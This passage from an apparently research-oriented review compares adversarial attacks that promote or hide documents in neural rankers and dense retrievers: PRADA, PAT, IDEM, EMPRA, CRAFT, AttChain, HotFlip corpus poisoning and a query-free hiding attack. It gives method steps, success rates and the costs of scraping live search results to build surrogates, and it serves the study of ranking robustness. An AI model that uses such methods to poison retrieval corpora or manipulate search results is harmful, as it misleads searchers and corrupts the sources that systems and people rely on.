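Qwen3-Embedding had to sort only about 1,000 candidates, whereas a first-stage dense retriever has to pick the page out of millions. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared their multi-view attack on such a retriever with PRADA and PAT. They gave the two older methods new targets, using PRADA to try to outrank the documents in the retriever's candidate set and making the retriever's top result the anchor for PAT. The experiment tests whether the methods work on a retriever, not whether documents already altered to fool another ranker also fool the retriever.

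They also included term spamming, an old trick that overwrites part of a page with query words and needs no model. The table shows the share of web documents that entered the first 100 candidates, grouped by their starting position.

| Method | From ranks 101–200 | From ranks 201–1,000 | From beyond 1,000 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT | 70.2% | 36.0% | 27.1% | 43.1% |
| PRADA | 74.7% | 43.1% | 33.0% | 50.9% |
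| Term spamming | 88.1% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 61.1% |
| Multi-view attack | 92.3% | 66.5% | 50.2% | 69.9% |

Crude spam beat both attacks designed for rerankers, but the multi-view attack beat spam. The order was the same on short passages, where the two reranker attacks got 38.6% and 46.4% of the mixed documents into the first 1,000, spam got 52.0% and the multi-view attack got 60.5%. The multi-view attack led by most on the documents that started furthest away.

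The comparison is a little unfair to PAT, which added ten words to each web document while the other methods could replace up to 50. It is also uneven because term spamming did not have to produce natural-looking text. Annotators judged 6% of its documents to be untouched, compared with 82% of the multi-view attack's documents and 85% of the originals.

To test real document transfer, Liu and colleagues took nine of the candidate documents for each of 200 queries, used PRADA and PAT to edit them to fool the reranker, and then gave the edited documents to the retriever.

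| Documents written for the reranker | Fell in the retriever's ranking | Average change in rank | Dropped out of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, web documents | 55.7% | 28.4% worse | 38.6% |
| PAT, web documents | 30.2% | 7.7% better | 22.1% |
| PRADA, passages | 49.6% | 20.9% worse | 10.6% |
| PAT, passages | 28.1% | 10.3% better | 6.3% |

PRADA had raised 96.7% of the web documents in the reranker's list, but the retriever then dropped more than a third of them before they reached the reranker. Those documents would have done better unaltered. Fewer passages dropped out, probably because the retriever kept 1,000 passages per query but only 100 web documents.

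PRADA may do more damage to a page's retrieval than PAT because it replaces words in the original text. If it changes "waterproof" to "watertight", the reranker may rank the page higher while the page's vector moves away from the query's. PAT keeps the original text and adds words that resemble the query, which on average helps a little with the retriever too.

Documents written for the retriever did not rank well with the reranker either. Liu and colleagues had the reranker sort the pages that the multi-view attack had brought into the candidate set. Pages from the mixed group finished at rank 78.6 out of 100 on average, and 2.1% of them reached the top ten. A page placed at random would finish at about rank 50 and have a 10% chance of reaching the top ten. None of the pages that had started beyond rank 1,000 reached the top ten. The attack would mostly fail a seller who wants readers, although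 Liu and colleagues interpret these results as a threat to rerankers.

The retriever was vulnerable to attacks built on a surrogate of the right type. The multi-view attack brought 69.9% of the mixed web documents into the candidate set when it used a copied dense retriever, compared with 71.1% when it used the victim's own retriever. On passages the figures were 60.5% and 61.6%. Errors in the copy thus lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point, while writing for the wrong type of model could lower the document's rank.

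Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the models process text. An attacker can target a cross-encoder by finding words that strengthen particular matches between the query and the page. A better match on one word may barely move the page's vector in a dense retriever, where the page's position relative to millions of others matters more.

### Poisoned passages that work on one retriever

In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found that documents mostly don't transfer well from one dense retriever to another, at least for one kind of attack. The type of model is therefore not the only thing that affects transfer.

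Corpus poisoning adds a few passages to a collection so that the retriever returns them for as many queries as possible. The method that Li and colleagues reproduced sorts a large set of training queries into clusters and writes one passage for each cluster. It starts from a random passage of 50 tokens. Up to 5,000 times, it picks a token at random, uses HotFlip to find 100 promising replacements, and keeps the best one if it raises the passage's average similarity to the queries in the cluster.

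Each passage took about four hours on their hardware. They cut that to 15 minutes, partly by using the fact that the average of many dot products equals one dot product with the average vector:

(1/n) Σ E(qᵢ) · E(a) = Ē · E(a),

where E(qᵢ) is the vector of a query, E(a) the vector of the passage and Ē the mean of the query vectors. The attacker can compute Ē in advance and then needs only one comparison per draft.

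Li and colleagues tested the attack with full access to the retriever, adding 50 such passages to a collection of 2.7 million from Wikipedia. With the original code, at least one of them appeared in the top 20 for 99.2% of test queries on a retriever called Contriever. The rate was much lower for other models, at 34.5% for ANCE and 7.0% for one version of DPR.

They then wrote passages to attack each of seven retrievers and tried them on the other six. Most success rates were 0.0%, with small effects in a few cases. They got the same result on MS MARCO. All seven are dense retrievers, so a similar architecture is not enough for an attack to transfer.

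Li and colleagues suspect that the passages depend too heavily on the gradients of the model they came from, and that each retriever represents tokens in its own way. They also measured something that makes this more concrete. When they attacked Contriever without using any queries, the vectors of the poisoned passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. These retrievers compare vectors by dot product, which grows with length:

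E(q) · E(a) = ‖E(q)‖ · ‖E(a)‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. A normal passage that points almost exactly towards the query, with a cosine of 0.9, gets 0.9 × 1.69 = 1.52 times the query's length. A poisoned passage with a cosine of only 0.2 gets 0.2 × 8.51 = 1.70 and wins. It doesn't have to be about the query at all. There is no reason why the same odd string of tokens should produce a long vector in another model, and on Dragon+, a stronger retriever, the attack could make the vectors only 8% longer than normal ones.

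The boot seller's task is easier than this one, because the seller needs to match only one query and can use its words. Here, fifty passages had to serve about 133,000 training questions, or some 2,700 each, so a passage could not simply repeat the words of its queries. One published passage includes the words "toilet expertise prologue werewolves seasonal unusual extinction judgment". The VerTox results also show that attacks can transfer to dense retrievers.

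### Relevance cues and model quirks

A common explanation for these results is that an edit transfers when it adds real signs of relevance to the document, such as the query's words in a sensible sentence, and fails to transfer when it exploits a quirk of one model.

A small model shows how this would work. Let an edit raise the score on ranker A by c + a and on ranker B by c + b. The part c is common to both rankers, while a and b are peculiar to each. The attacker tries many edits on A and picks one with a gain of g. If the parts are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected gain on B is

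g × Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(a)).

Suppose g is 4. If the candidate edits are random strings whose gains on A come mostly from A's quirks, with Var(c) = 1 and Var(a) = 3, the expected gain on B is 1. If they are sentences about the query, with Var(c) = 3 and Var(a) = 1, the expected gain on B is 3. The attacker's choice of candidates therefore affects transfer as much as the surrogate does.

One of Bigdeli and colleagues' examples shows such a sentence. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", the target passage, which is about tax forms for employees of a congregation, starts at rank 72. CRAFT opens the passage with a sentence that begins "The process of filling out income tax returns involves carefully reviewing each section", and the passage rises to rank 4. IDEM adds "Income tax returns are required for receipt of your income tax return" at the end, and the passage rises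 only to rank 60. Neither sentence helps anyone fill out a form, but both repeat words from the query, so any ranker that gives weight to those words should score the passage somewhat higher.

Much of the evidence fits this explanation. On RankZephyr, sentences keep 30% to 46% of the top-10 rate they had on MiniLM, while Brittle-BERT's nonsense triggers keep 5%. Plain query words beat PRADA's synonyms on the dense retriever. The poisoned passages, which have the least to do with any particular query, hardly transfer. CRAFT, which transfers best to RankZephyr, learned from sentences that had to include at least five key terms, or close equivalents, from the query and its top results.

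Other results suggest that two categories are too few. Brittle-BERT's triggers put 42.1% of the Easy-5 documents into MiniLM's top ten on the 2019 TREC queries and 48.3% into ELECTRA's. Some of those triggers contain words related to the query, but this is unlikely to explain all of their effect. Models with similar designs and training data probably also share some quirks.

The preference for the start of a document is probably one of these. While preparing CRAFT's training data, Bigdeli and colleagues tried sentences at every position in each document and kept the best version. Among the Easy-5 documents, 72.9% reached MiniLM's top ten when the best position was the very start, compared with 22.4% when it was after the fourth sentence or later. The two groups contain different documents, so position may not explain the whole gap. Still, a sentence about tax returns gives a reader the same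 information wherever it appears, so a ranker that scores a document much higher when that sentence comes first is not measuring relevance alone.

The explanation also doesn't easily account for how much less effective even the fluent attacks become. If CRAFT's sentences were real evidence of relevance, a better ranker should reward them, yet RankZephyr lets in fewer than half as many of the documents. Perhaps the sentences are weak evidence that small cross-encoders overvalue. The attacks would then transfer partly because rankers share the mistake of treating a mention of the topic as an answer, and this transfer should decline as rankers get better at telling the two apart.

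### What research on image classifiers adds

Most general research on transfer concerns image classifiers, and it counts against the strict version of the explanation. Szegedy and colleagues altered images without adding any real sign of the wrong class, yet the images often fooled a second network too. At least for images, then, separate models can share quirks that are meaningless to humans.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues found in 2016 that the gradients of a substitute and its victim were correlated, and simple calculus shows why this matters. Move the input a small distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, g_A, and the victim's score changes by roughly

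ε × ‖g_B‖ × cos(g_A, g_B),

where g_B is the victim's own gradient. If the cosine between the two gradients is 0.3, the attacker gets 30% of the effect that full access would give for a step of the same size. If it is zero, the step does nothing on average.

Quirks should transfer less between text rankers than between image classifiers. Two image classifiers can receive the same pixels, so their gradients are in the same space. Text rankers share only the words, because each has its own embeddings and often its own way of splitting words into tokens. A made-up word like PAT's "torvolf" may therefore break into different pieces in another model. A text attack also has to move from one word to another, which is rarely a small step. The near-zero results for poisoned passages fit this expectation, but it is of little use in predicting how well fluent sentences transfer.

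### What would refute the explanation

None of the experiments compares edits that were equally strong to begin with. CRAFT starts from 44.5% on MiniLM and Brittle-BERT from 12.9%, so CRAFT might keep more of its effect on RankZephyr because it had raised the documents further above competing ones. A better test would pair nonsense triggers with fluent sentences that produce the same gain in MiniLM's score and measure both on RankZephyr. If the nonsense kept as much of its effect as the sentences did, the explanation would be wrong. Repeating the test on triggers with and without words from the query would show whether fluency matters or only the query words do.

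To test whether imitation itself helps, someone would have to train a close copy of MiniLM, write PAT triggers and IDEM sentences on it, and compare them on RankZephyr with ones written on the Natural Questions ranker. A close copy might help because it would rank documents by relevance more accurately. It might also hurt, because the copy would learn MiniLM's quirks along with what MiniLM gets right, and the attack could use its few words to exploit those quirks.

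## Does an attacker need to train a copy at all?

The boot seller could paste "waterproof boots" at the top of the page without training a copy. Chen and colleagues tested this baseline, called Query+, alongside IDEM. It moved 86.9% of the Easy-5 documents and 47.8% of the Hard-5 documents into MiniLM's top ten.

On Easy-5, IDEM reached 87.4%, beating the pasted query by only 25 documents out of 5,000, and it needed a copy trained on 6,837 of the victim's result lists to do so. With either of the weaker surrogates, every attack in the comparison did worse than the pasted query. A good copy helped more on Hard-5, where Brittle-BERT reached 61.5% and IDEM 54.3%.

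Wu and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022. Overwriting 20 words in each passage with repeated query words raised the ranking of 99.5% of passages, compared with 91.4% for PRADA. PRADA did better on web documents, raising 96.7% of them, compared with 93.1% for repeated query words. These figures include rises of only one place.

*Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested term spamming against a BERT reranker, using web documents that started between ranks 30 and 60. Term spamming moved 84.3% of them into the top ten, compared with 69.3% for PRADA, 78.1% for PAT and 85.6% for IDEM.

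### Do readers notice the pasted query?

The researchers who built the more elaborate attacks reply that repeated or pasted query words are easy to spot. Wu and colleagues' annotators judged 85% of PRADA's documents to be untouched, but hardly any of those with repeated query words. They also rated the grammar of the repetitive documents at 1.69 out of 5, compared with 3.23 for PRADA's and 3.50 for the originals. Spam filters that look for query words also catch repetition easily.

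The reply is weaker when the query is pasted only once. Chen and colleagues' annotators judged just 36% of the Query+ documents to be normal, but the shares for PRADA (45%), Brittle-BERT (50%) and PAT (55%) were also low. The study also measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The Easy-5 originals averaged 37.3 and the Query+ documents 45.4, while PAT's averaged 50.9, PRADA's 94.4 and Brittle-BERT's 107.9. By this measure, pasting the query damages the text less than any of these three older attacks. Only IDEM, at 36.4, has a clear advantage over pasting the query.

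How odd the pasted words look also depends on the page. A question about carrying babies looks strange at the top of a passage about bonding, but "Waterproof boots" looks normal at the top of a product page for boots.

### A public ranker in place of the copy

*EMPRA* argues against training a copy because of the cost. Its experiments measure how much less successful attacks are when the attacker uses an unmodified public ranker instead.

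EMPRA takes a sentence from the document and moves its embedding E towards the embedding A of an anchor text:

E ← E + η · clip(∇cos(E, A), −ε, ε).

The anchor can be the query, the victim's top result, or the sentence in that result most similar to the original sentence. The clip function limits each step to keep the new sentence close to the original. With η at 0.1, ε at 0.01 and 25 steps, no coordinate of the embedding can move by more than 0.025 in total. A second component turns the moved embedding back into text by writing a sentence, comparing its embedding with the moved one, and revising the sentence.

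The table compares six rankers as guides for choosing a sentence and its position. The victim is MiniLM, which has an MRR@10 of 39.5.

| Ranker that guides EMPRA | Its MRR@10 | Easy-5 in top ten | Hard-5 in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from 6,837 queries | 37.0 | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Copy from 200 queries | 23.0 | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| MPNet, trained on Natural Questions | 19.6 | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| DistilBERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 16.6 | 84.4% | 45.4% |
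| Sentence-T5, trained on question-answer and inference data | 18.9 | 82.5% | 46.0% |
| BERT, trained on Natural Questions | 21.0 | 74.3% | 35.1% |
| None (Query+) | – | 86.9% | 47.8% |

A public ranker guides the attack about as well as a copy made from 200 queries, and it doesn't have to rank accurately. DistilBERT ranks these passages less accurately than BM25, which scores 18.4, but guides the attack better than the most accurate public model.

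*EMPRA* concludes that the large copy's advantage is too small to justify training it. The large copy beats the best public ranker by about 10 points on Easy-5 and 17 on Hard-5, which an attacker with many pages might well find worthwhile. In the table, EMPRA does worse than pasting in the query with every guide except the large copy. The gap is nearly 13 points with the BERT model and less than five with the others, so the benefit of the extra work with these guides is more natural text.

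### A copy also helps against rankers it didn't copy

*EMPRA* tested the same documents on two other cross-encoders, which helps show what a copy contributes. The table gives the share of Easy-5 documents that ranked in the top ten. "Copy" is the large copy of MiniLM, and "public" is the BERT model trained on Natural Questions.

| Attack and guide | MiniLM | ELECTRA | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
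| PAT, copy | 30.6% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
| PAT, public | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Brittle-BERT, copy | 81.3% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Brittle-BERT, public | 43.4% | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| EMPRA, copy | 95.6% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| EMPRA, public | 74.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% |

The copy of MiniLM helps almost as much against ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa as it does against MiniLM, so most of its benefit can't come from learning MiniLM's peculiarities. The benefit more likely comes from the data. All three victims were trained on MS MARCO, and the copy learned from lists for MS MARCO queries, while the public ranker was trained on neither MS MARCO nor those lists.

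If this is right, an attacker could download a ranker trained on MS MARCO instead of training a copy. *EMPRA* didn't test this, and the closest evidence suggests otherwise. In *Order-Disorder*, PAT worked much less well when guided by such a ranker than when guided by the copy. That result may not carry over to EMPRA, which depends far less on the surrogate's gradients than PAT does.

### A language model that tests its drafts on the victim

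An attacker can also have a language model rewrite the page. In *EMPRA*'s tests, GPT-4 received the query, the document and a single instruction to make the document rank high while keeping its content and structure. This put 65.0% of the Easy-5 documents and 28.7% of the Hard-5 documents into the top ten, both well below the rates for Query+. The model was a preview version from November 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

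AttChain, the method in *Attack-in-the-Chain*, gives the language model feedback from the victim. In each of five rounds, it samples 20 documents that rank above the page, favouring those near the top. The language model picks five of these as anchors and writes a new version of the page for each one, using key phrases from the anchor. AttChain submits the five versions to the victim and keeps the one that ranks best.

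The number of words the model may change depends on how far the page is from the anchor:

words = 25 × (current rank − anchor's rank) / original rank.

If the boot page is at rank 80 and the anchor at rank 16, the model may change 20 words. If that lifts the page to rank 20 and the next anchor is at rank 4, the model may change five more. Early rounds therefore make large changes, which later rounds refine.

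With GPT-3.5 writing the text, AttChain brought 94.9% of the web documents from ranks 30 to 60 into the BERT reranker's top ten. With Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the share was 92.3%. GPT-3.5's share fell to 85.2% when AttChain used the top five documents as anchors instead of letting the model choose them. Of documents from the bottom of the 100-document list, AttChain with GPT-3.5 brought 39.1% into the top ten, compared with 25.8% for IDEM and 23.6% for term spamming.

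Liu and colleagues report that AttChain sends the victim an average of 25 queries per page, for five versions in each of five rounds, compared with 72.4 for IDEM, 74.8 for PAT and 218.4 for PRADA. IDEM and PAT don't submit drafts, so their figures must consist mainly of each page's share of the queries used to train the copy. That share shrinks as the attacker promotes more pages. A copy trained on 6,837 lists takes fewer queries per page than AttChain once the attacker promotes more than about 270 pages. For a copy trained on 200 lists, the threshold is eight pages.

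The attacker can collect lists for training a copy with ordinary searches, but each of AttChain's checks requires the search engine to index a new draft. If indexing takes three days and the seller tests one draft at a time, 25 checks take 75 days.

AttChain's other drawback is that it rewrites the page. In one published example, the query was "treating tension headaches medication" and the page, a chart of headache locations, started at rank 98. The original text attributed headaches to overactivity of, or problems with, pain-sensitive structures in the head. AttChain changed the cause to "strain or pressure and overactivity" and inserted phrases about specific treatments and drugs. The page rose to rank 2 and the new text reads well, but it makes a different medical claim.

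Feedback from the victim evidently does not guarantee a stronger attack. Bigdeli and colleagues re-tested AttChain, which uses such feedback, in 2026. On the 2019 TREC queries, it brought 64.8% of the Easy-5 documents into the top ten, barely more than IDEM's 63.9% and well below EMPRA's 78.7%. On Hard-5 it beat IDEM more clearly, by 35.0% to 26.2%, but EMPRA reached 44.2%. AttChain's Easy-5 documents also differed from the originals by 38.8 tokens on average, which is a lot for passages that average 58 words.

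### A language model trained on rank outcomes

Bigdeli and colleagues object that AttChain needs constant access to the victim. CRAFT uses similar feedback, but collects most of it in advance and trains a language model on the results in three stages.

The first stage produces examples. For each of 1,000 queries, Qwen3-32B, an open language model, uses the top five results to write sentences that promote a target document. CRAFT inserts each sentence at different positions and has MiniLM rank the edited document. If no version reaches the top ten, CRAFT gives the language model its best attempts and has it try again, up to five times. The sentences must not answer the query or contain it outright, which deliberately rules out Query+.

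This process brought 62.2% of the Easy-5 documents and 29.1% of the Hard-5 documents into the top ten. Bigdeli and colleagues kept the 3,110 Easy-5 examples that reached the top ten and the 2,470 Hard-5 examples that reached the top 50, and trained CRAFT on most of them.

In the second stage, they fine-tuned two other language models, with 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, to reproduce the successful sentences. This teaches the models what such sentences look like, but not which of two plausible sentences will rank higher.

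The third stage, direct preference optimisation, teaches that difference. The fine-tuned model writes several sentences for the same document, and MiniLM ranks the results. CRAFT pairs the best sentence that reached the top ten, s⁺, with the best one that missed it, s⁻. A sentence that takes the page to rank 11 is a more useful contrast than one that leaves it at rank 80, because the model has to learn what made the small difference. The loss is

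L = −log σ(β [log π(s⁺) − log π(s⁻)]),

where π is the probability that the model gives a sentence, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. If both sentences are equally likely, the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1 and a gap of 10 between the two logarithms, it falls to 0.31. Standard versions of this loss also compare the model with its earlier self to stop it drifting too far, a term that the printed formula leaves out.

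| In MiniLM's top ten (70-billion model) | Fine-tuning only | With preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, Easy-5 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| MS MARCO, Hard-5 | 9.2% | 22.2% |
| TREC 2019, Easy-5 | 66.0% | 79.5% |
| TREC 2019, Hard-5 | 39.7% | 56.9% |

Much of CRAFT's strength thus comes from learning MiniLM's preferences between similar sentences. The amount of data matters too. With 40% of the examples, the smaller writer moved about 11% of the MS MARCO Easy-5 documents into the top ten, compared with 37% with the full set of examples.

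CRAFT learns what MiniLM ranks highly without training a copy of it, so MiniLM acts as a surrogate when the victim is any other ranker. This is also the practical way to use CRAFT, because the first stage edits 10,000 documents, and even one check per document on the victim would mean getting a search engine to index and rank 10,000 drafts. An attacker can download MiniLM for free and run it privately as often as needed. CRAFT still did better than the older attacks on most measures when other rankers scored its documents.

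The CRAFT experiments don't test Query+, which pastes the query into the document, although *EMPRA*, also led by Bigdeli, did. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Query+ beat IDEM guided by the Natural Questions ranker by 21.6 points on Easy-5. CRAFT beat what is probably a similar version of IDEM by 15.6 points on the TREC queries. The two comparisons use different queries, so they don't show that pasting the query would beat CRAFT, but nothing published with CRAFT rules it out.

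### Hiding a document without knowing the query

All of these methods require the attacker to choose a query. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement and reverses the goal, so the attacker tries to hide a document from search. The attacker might be someone who can edit a wiki page or reply in a forum thread but knows nothing about the retriever, the rest of the collection or what people will search for.

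The attack adds ten tokens to the end of the document. Its surrogate is Qwen1.5-4B, a general language model that Li and colleagues used without training it on retrieval or on any victim's results. The same model writes sample queries that the document might answer. The attack then looks for an edited document d′ that solves

min over d′ of max over X of sim(d′, X),

where X is any text on the document's topic. It alternates between two steps. The first changes the ten tokens to make the document less similar to the closest sample query, and the second changes the sample queries to bring them closer to the document again. The tokens therefore have to work against a moving set of queries. One document takes about 23 seconds.

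Li and colleagues tested the attack on seven dense retrievers, using four sets of difficult questions from the BRIGHT benchmark. A successful attack lowers Recall@50, the share of the correct documents that appear in the first 50 results.

| Retriever | Recall@50 before | Recall@50 after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.375 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.396 | 0.354 |
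| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Jina v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 |
| Granite R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 |

The attack hides some documents, but most can still be found. It works best on Qwen1.5-7B, which belongs to the same model family as the surrogate, probably because related models represent individual words in similar ways. Consistent with this, comparing the surrogate's first-layer word vectors instead of its final ones lowered Recall@25 on the economics questions from 0.289 to 0.223 for Qwen1.5-7B, but only from 0.360 to 0.351 for Jina.

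Li and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect transfer. Good retrievers place texts on the same topic close together, so a document that leaves its topic's cluster on one retriever should leave it on another. This argument treats a document as off-topic once the surrogate places it outside the cluster. But the document's topic hasn't changed, only where the surrogate places it. A better retriever might still place it in the right cluster, which would explain why the effects are mostly small.

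Reversing the attack to promote a document barely worked. When Li and colleagues tried to make one randomly chosen document appear for every economics query, its Recall@50 rose from 0.00227 to 0.00601. They don't expect the method to help a page that is already on topic, like the boot seller's. Hiding competitors wouldn't help much either, since a page at rank 80 would need 70 of them to disappear to reach rank 10.

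One of their baselines shows how much easier it is to promote a document than to hide it. They gave a language model the true query and told it to write text that would make the document harder to find. Recall@50 instead rose on all seven retrievers, from 0.442 to 0.494 on Qwen1.5-7B, probably because the added text was still about the topic.

### When imitation still pays

The table compares what an attacker needs for each method. An attacker using a public ranker or CRAFT may also want the victim's current results for the target query, which takes one search.

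| Method | Queries to the victim | Computing | Must the attacker know the query? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query insertion | None | None | Yes |
| Public ranker (IDEM, EMPRA) | None | About 8 seconds per page for the smaller version of IDEM | Yes |
| Live feedback (AttChain) | 25 drafts per page | A language model, without training | Yes |
| Trained writer (CRAFT) | None, if a public ranker gives the feedback | Four 48 GB graphics processors to train, one to write | Yes |
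| Hiding with an untrained surrogate | None | About 23 seconds per page | No |
| Imitation | 200 to 6,837 searches, once per victim | Training a BERT-sized model, then writing each page | Yes |

For one page and one query, the seller has little reason to train a copy. Putting the query in the heading is free and did as well in these tests as most methods that need a surrogate.

Training a copy is worthwhile when the attacker has hundreds of pages to promote, can't paste the query into them, and needs most of them to reach the top ten. The large copy raises EMPRA's success on Easy-5 from about 85% to 96%, and the attacker only has to train it once for all the pages. A copy also helps more with pages that start far down the list, and with attacks such as PAT that build their text from the surrogate's gradients.

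Imitation may be most useful against a ranker trained on private data, which none of these experiments covers. Their rerankers are mostly public models trained on public data, so other public rankers resemble them. If a shop trains its ranker on its own sales and clicks, the ranker may favor things that no public model has learned to favor, such as brand names, stock levels or delivery times. An outsider could then learn what it favors only from its result lists.

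## Can an outsider collect enough results from a live search engine?

Google trains its ranking partly on its own users' searches and clicks, so an outsider could learn things from a copy that no public ranker has learned. But making a copy takes many result lists, and Google has made them much harder to collect since 2025. In the experiments, the researchers ran the victim themselves, so they could produce as many lists as they wanted. In Order-Disorder, Liu and colleagues simply assume that the attacker can get the lists. Chen and colleagues warn that collecting so much data from a real system may be infeasible.

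### Counting page loads

Chen and colleagues' best imitation model used the top 29 results for 6,837 queries. A public results page shows about ten results, so collecting them would take three page loads per query, or 20,511 in total. The table gives the page loads for other depths and the number of training pairs in each list.

| Results per query | Page loads for 200 queries | Page loads for 6,837 queries | Pairs per query |
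|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 6,837 | 45 |
| 20 | 400 | 13,674 | 190 |
| 30 | 600 | 20,511 | 435 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 68,370 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 683,700 | 499,500 |

A person who loads a page every 30 seconds for eight hours a day would need about three weeks to load all 20,511 pages. The 600 pages for 200 queries would take five hours, but the copy that Chen and colleagues trained on 200 queries was poor.

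If the attacker collects only the first page of results, each query gives 45 pairs instead of 406, or about 308,000 in total. That is still nearly four times as many pairs as the 200-query copy had, and from a much wider range of queries. A copy trained on first-page results might therefore turn out reasonably well, though Chen and colleagues didn't train one.

A short list limits other recipes more. PRADA, which pairs only the first result with the others, gets nine pairs from a list of ten instead of 99 from a list of 100. The version that Liu and colleagues used for ClueWeb09 treats the top 20 results as relevant and pairs them with the rest, so a list of ten gives no pairs. Order-Disorder's preferred mix combines the top 25 results with four chosen at random from the rest of the list, which an outsider mostly can't see. The nearest alternative, the top 29 alone, gave a slightly less faithful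 copy.

Even a patient attacker cannot collect lists of 1,000 results from Google. In *Poisoned Google SERPs*, a study by Nozzle, a company that tracks rankings for website owners, a normal set of results for "white label local seo" ran to ten pages. In a companion study, Nozzle's *Google Plays Dumb*, the normal results for "easy strawberry jam" ran to only three. The first of those three pages listed ordinary web results from just six sites, alongside an AI-written answer and a block of videos, and six results form only 15 pairs.

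The attacker also needs the full text of the documents. MS MARCO supplied it in the experiments, but a Google results page shows only a title and a short extract for each result. Collecting 29 results for each of 6,837 queries could require downloading up to 198,000 pages from other people's websites.

### Lists that don't stay the same

Each experiment on copying a reranker collected its lists from one fixed model. Google's results vary by place and device, and Nozzle collects separate lists for desktop computers, iPhones and Android phones, in areas as small as a postal code. An attacker can handle this by always searching from the same place on the same type of device, without signing in. The copy will then work best for searchers in that place.

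Changes over time are harder to avoid. Before September 2026, Nozzle found that 88.5% of the sites in a list of results were still there the next time it collected the same list, so even a perfect copy of one day's results would differ somewhat from the next set. The search-data company DemandSphere has also logged 173 Google updates since 2000, or about one every two months. Three weeks of collecting could easily include an update, and the attacker would then be training a single surrogate on results from two different rankers.

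### How access has narrowed since 2025

The easiest legal way to collect results was to buy them through the Bing Search APIs, which Microsoft shut down on 11 August 2025. Each request returned up to 50 ranked results, so 6,837 requests would have covered the whole training set. Microsoft directed customers to a service that passes search results to a language model without giving the developer the raw list.

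In September 2025, Google stopped supporting "num=100", a URL parameter that put 100 search results on one page. The search-marketing newsletter *Content Caffeine #51* reported that Google had confirmed the change was intentional. Collecting the top 30 results now took three page loads instead of one. In response, DemandSphere made the top 50 its default depth. Fifty results are still enough for Chen and colleagues' training recipe, but the company has to load five pages to collect them.

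Google had already disrupted automated collection in January 2025. DemandSphere's *Observations on the January SERPpocalypse* ("SERP" stands for search engine results page) describes changes that stopped most rank trackers from collecting accurate data, although DemandSphere itself was working again within about a day of being hit.

The restrictions of 2026 have lasted longer. Rank trackers send their requests through residential proxies, networks of home internet connections that make automated searches look like those of ordinary users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* that one of the largest, NetNut, disappeared in July. DemandSphere's founder, Ray Grieselhuber, attributes this to a seizure by US authorities working with Google. The authorities alleged that NetNut had built a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The company's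 parent disputes this.

On 27 August, Google began masking the web addresses in its results, according to DemandSphere's *URLs in Google SERPs are being masked* (2026). An attacker needs those addresses to download the pages. DemandSphere had a countermeasure running the same day, but in mid-September requests to Google began failing in large numbers. A month later, *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that many rank-tracking tools were still having problems.

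### Results that are wrong on purpose

Some of the automated requests that got through in September returned false results. Nozzle compared 27.5 million results pages with earlier ones for the same searches. It counted a page as poisoned if more than half of the usual sites were missing and came back later. By that definition, 8.0% of the pages were poisoned between 13 September and 9 October, compared with 0.17% before. On the worst days, a quarter of the pages were poisoned.

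The poisoned pages look normal, but one for "white label local seo", a search for marketing companies, listed a steakhouse in Jackson Hole and a directory of county health departments. The second Nozzle study covers 248 million pages and a related fault, in which the results answer only part of the query. For example, the poisoned results for "easy strawberry jam" were about a television series called Easy. The fault affected 13.9% of the results Nozzle checked from 16 September, and 39.9% on the worst day.

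Other companies report similar problems. DemandSphere found wrong results on about 11% of the pages it collects each day. AccuRanker found that 40% of its first desktop attempts on 24 October returned swapped results. All of these companies sell ranking data and can only infer Google's intentions. Nozzle and Grieselhuber believe that Google is trying to stop AI companies from using its results to answer questions. *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (Montti, 2026) raises the same possibility.

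False results are worse than blocked requests for an attacker training a surrogate, because the attacker may not notice them. The damage depends on which page of results is false. Suppose the attacker collects 29 results over three pages, and only the second page is false. Its 10 unrelated results appear above the nine real ones on the third page, so 90 of the 406 pairs of results train the surrogate to rank an unrelated result above a relevant one. If only the first page is false, 190 pairs are wrong.

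At first, second pages were targeted more often than first pages. From 17 to 29 September, between a fifth and two fifths of second pages each day ignored part of the query, and nearly all of these followed a normal first page. If 30% of an attacker's queries had a false second page, about 7% of training pairs would be reversed. The published copying experiments all used genuine lists, so they don't show how much harm this would do, but it would probably weaken the copy without ruining it. An attacker who collected only first pages would have avoided most of the problem during that period.

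An attacker can also filter out much of the false data. Nozzle found that 77.9% of poisoned pages had their usual sites back within three days, so collecting the results a second or third time would expose most of them. On AccuRanker's worst day, its checks reduced the share of desktop keywords with swapped results from 40% to 3.2%. But the tracking companies can compare each page with months of earlier ones. An attacker who is just starting has no such record and would have to collect every list at least twice, which brings the total for 6,837 queries to about 41,000 page loads.

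### The lawsuit against SerpApi

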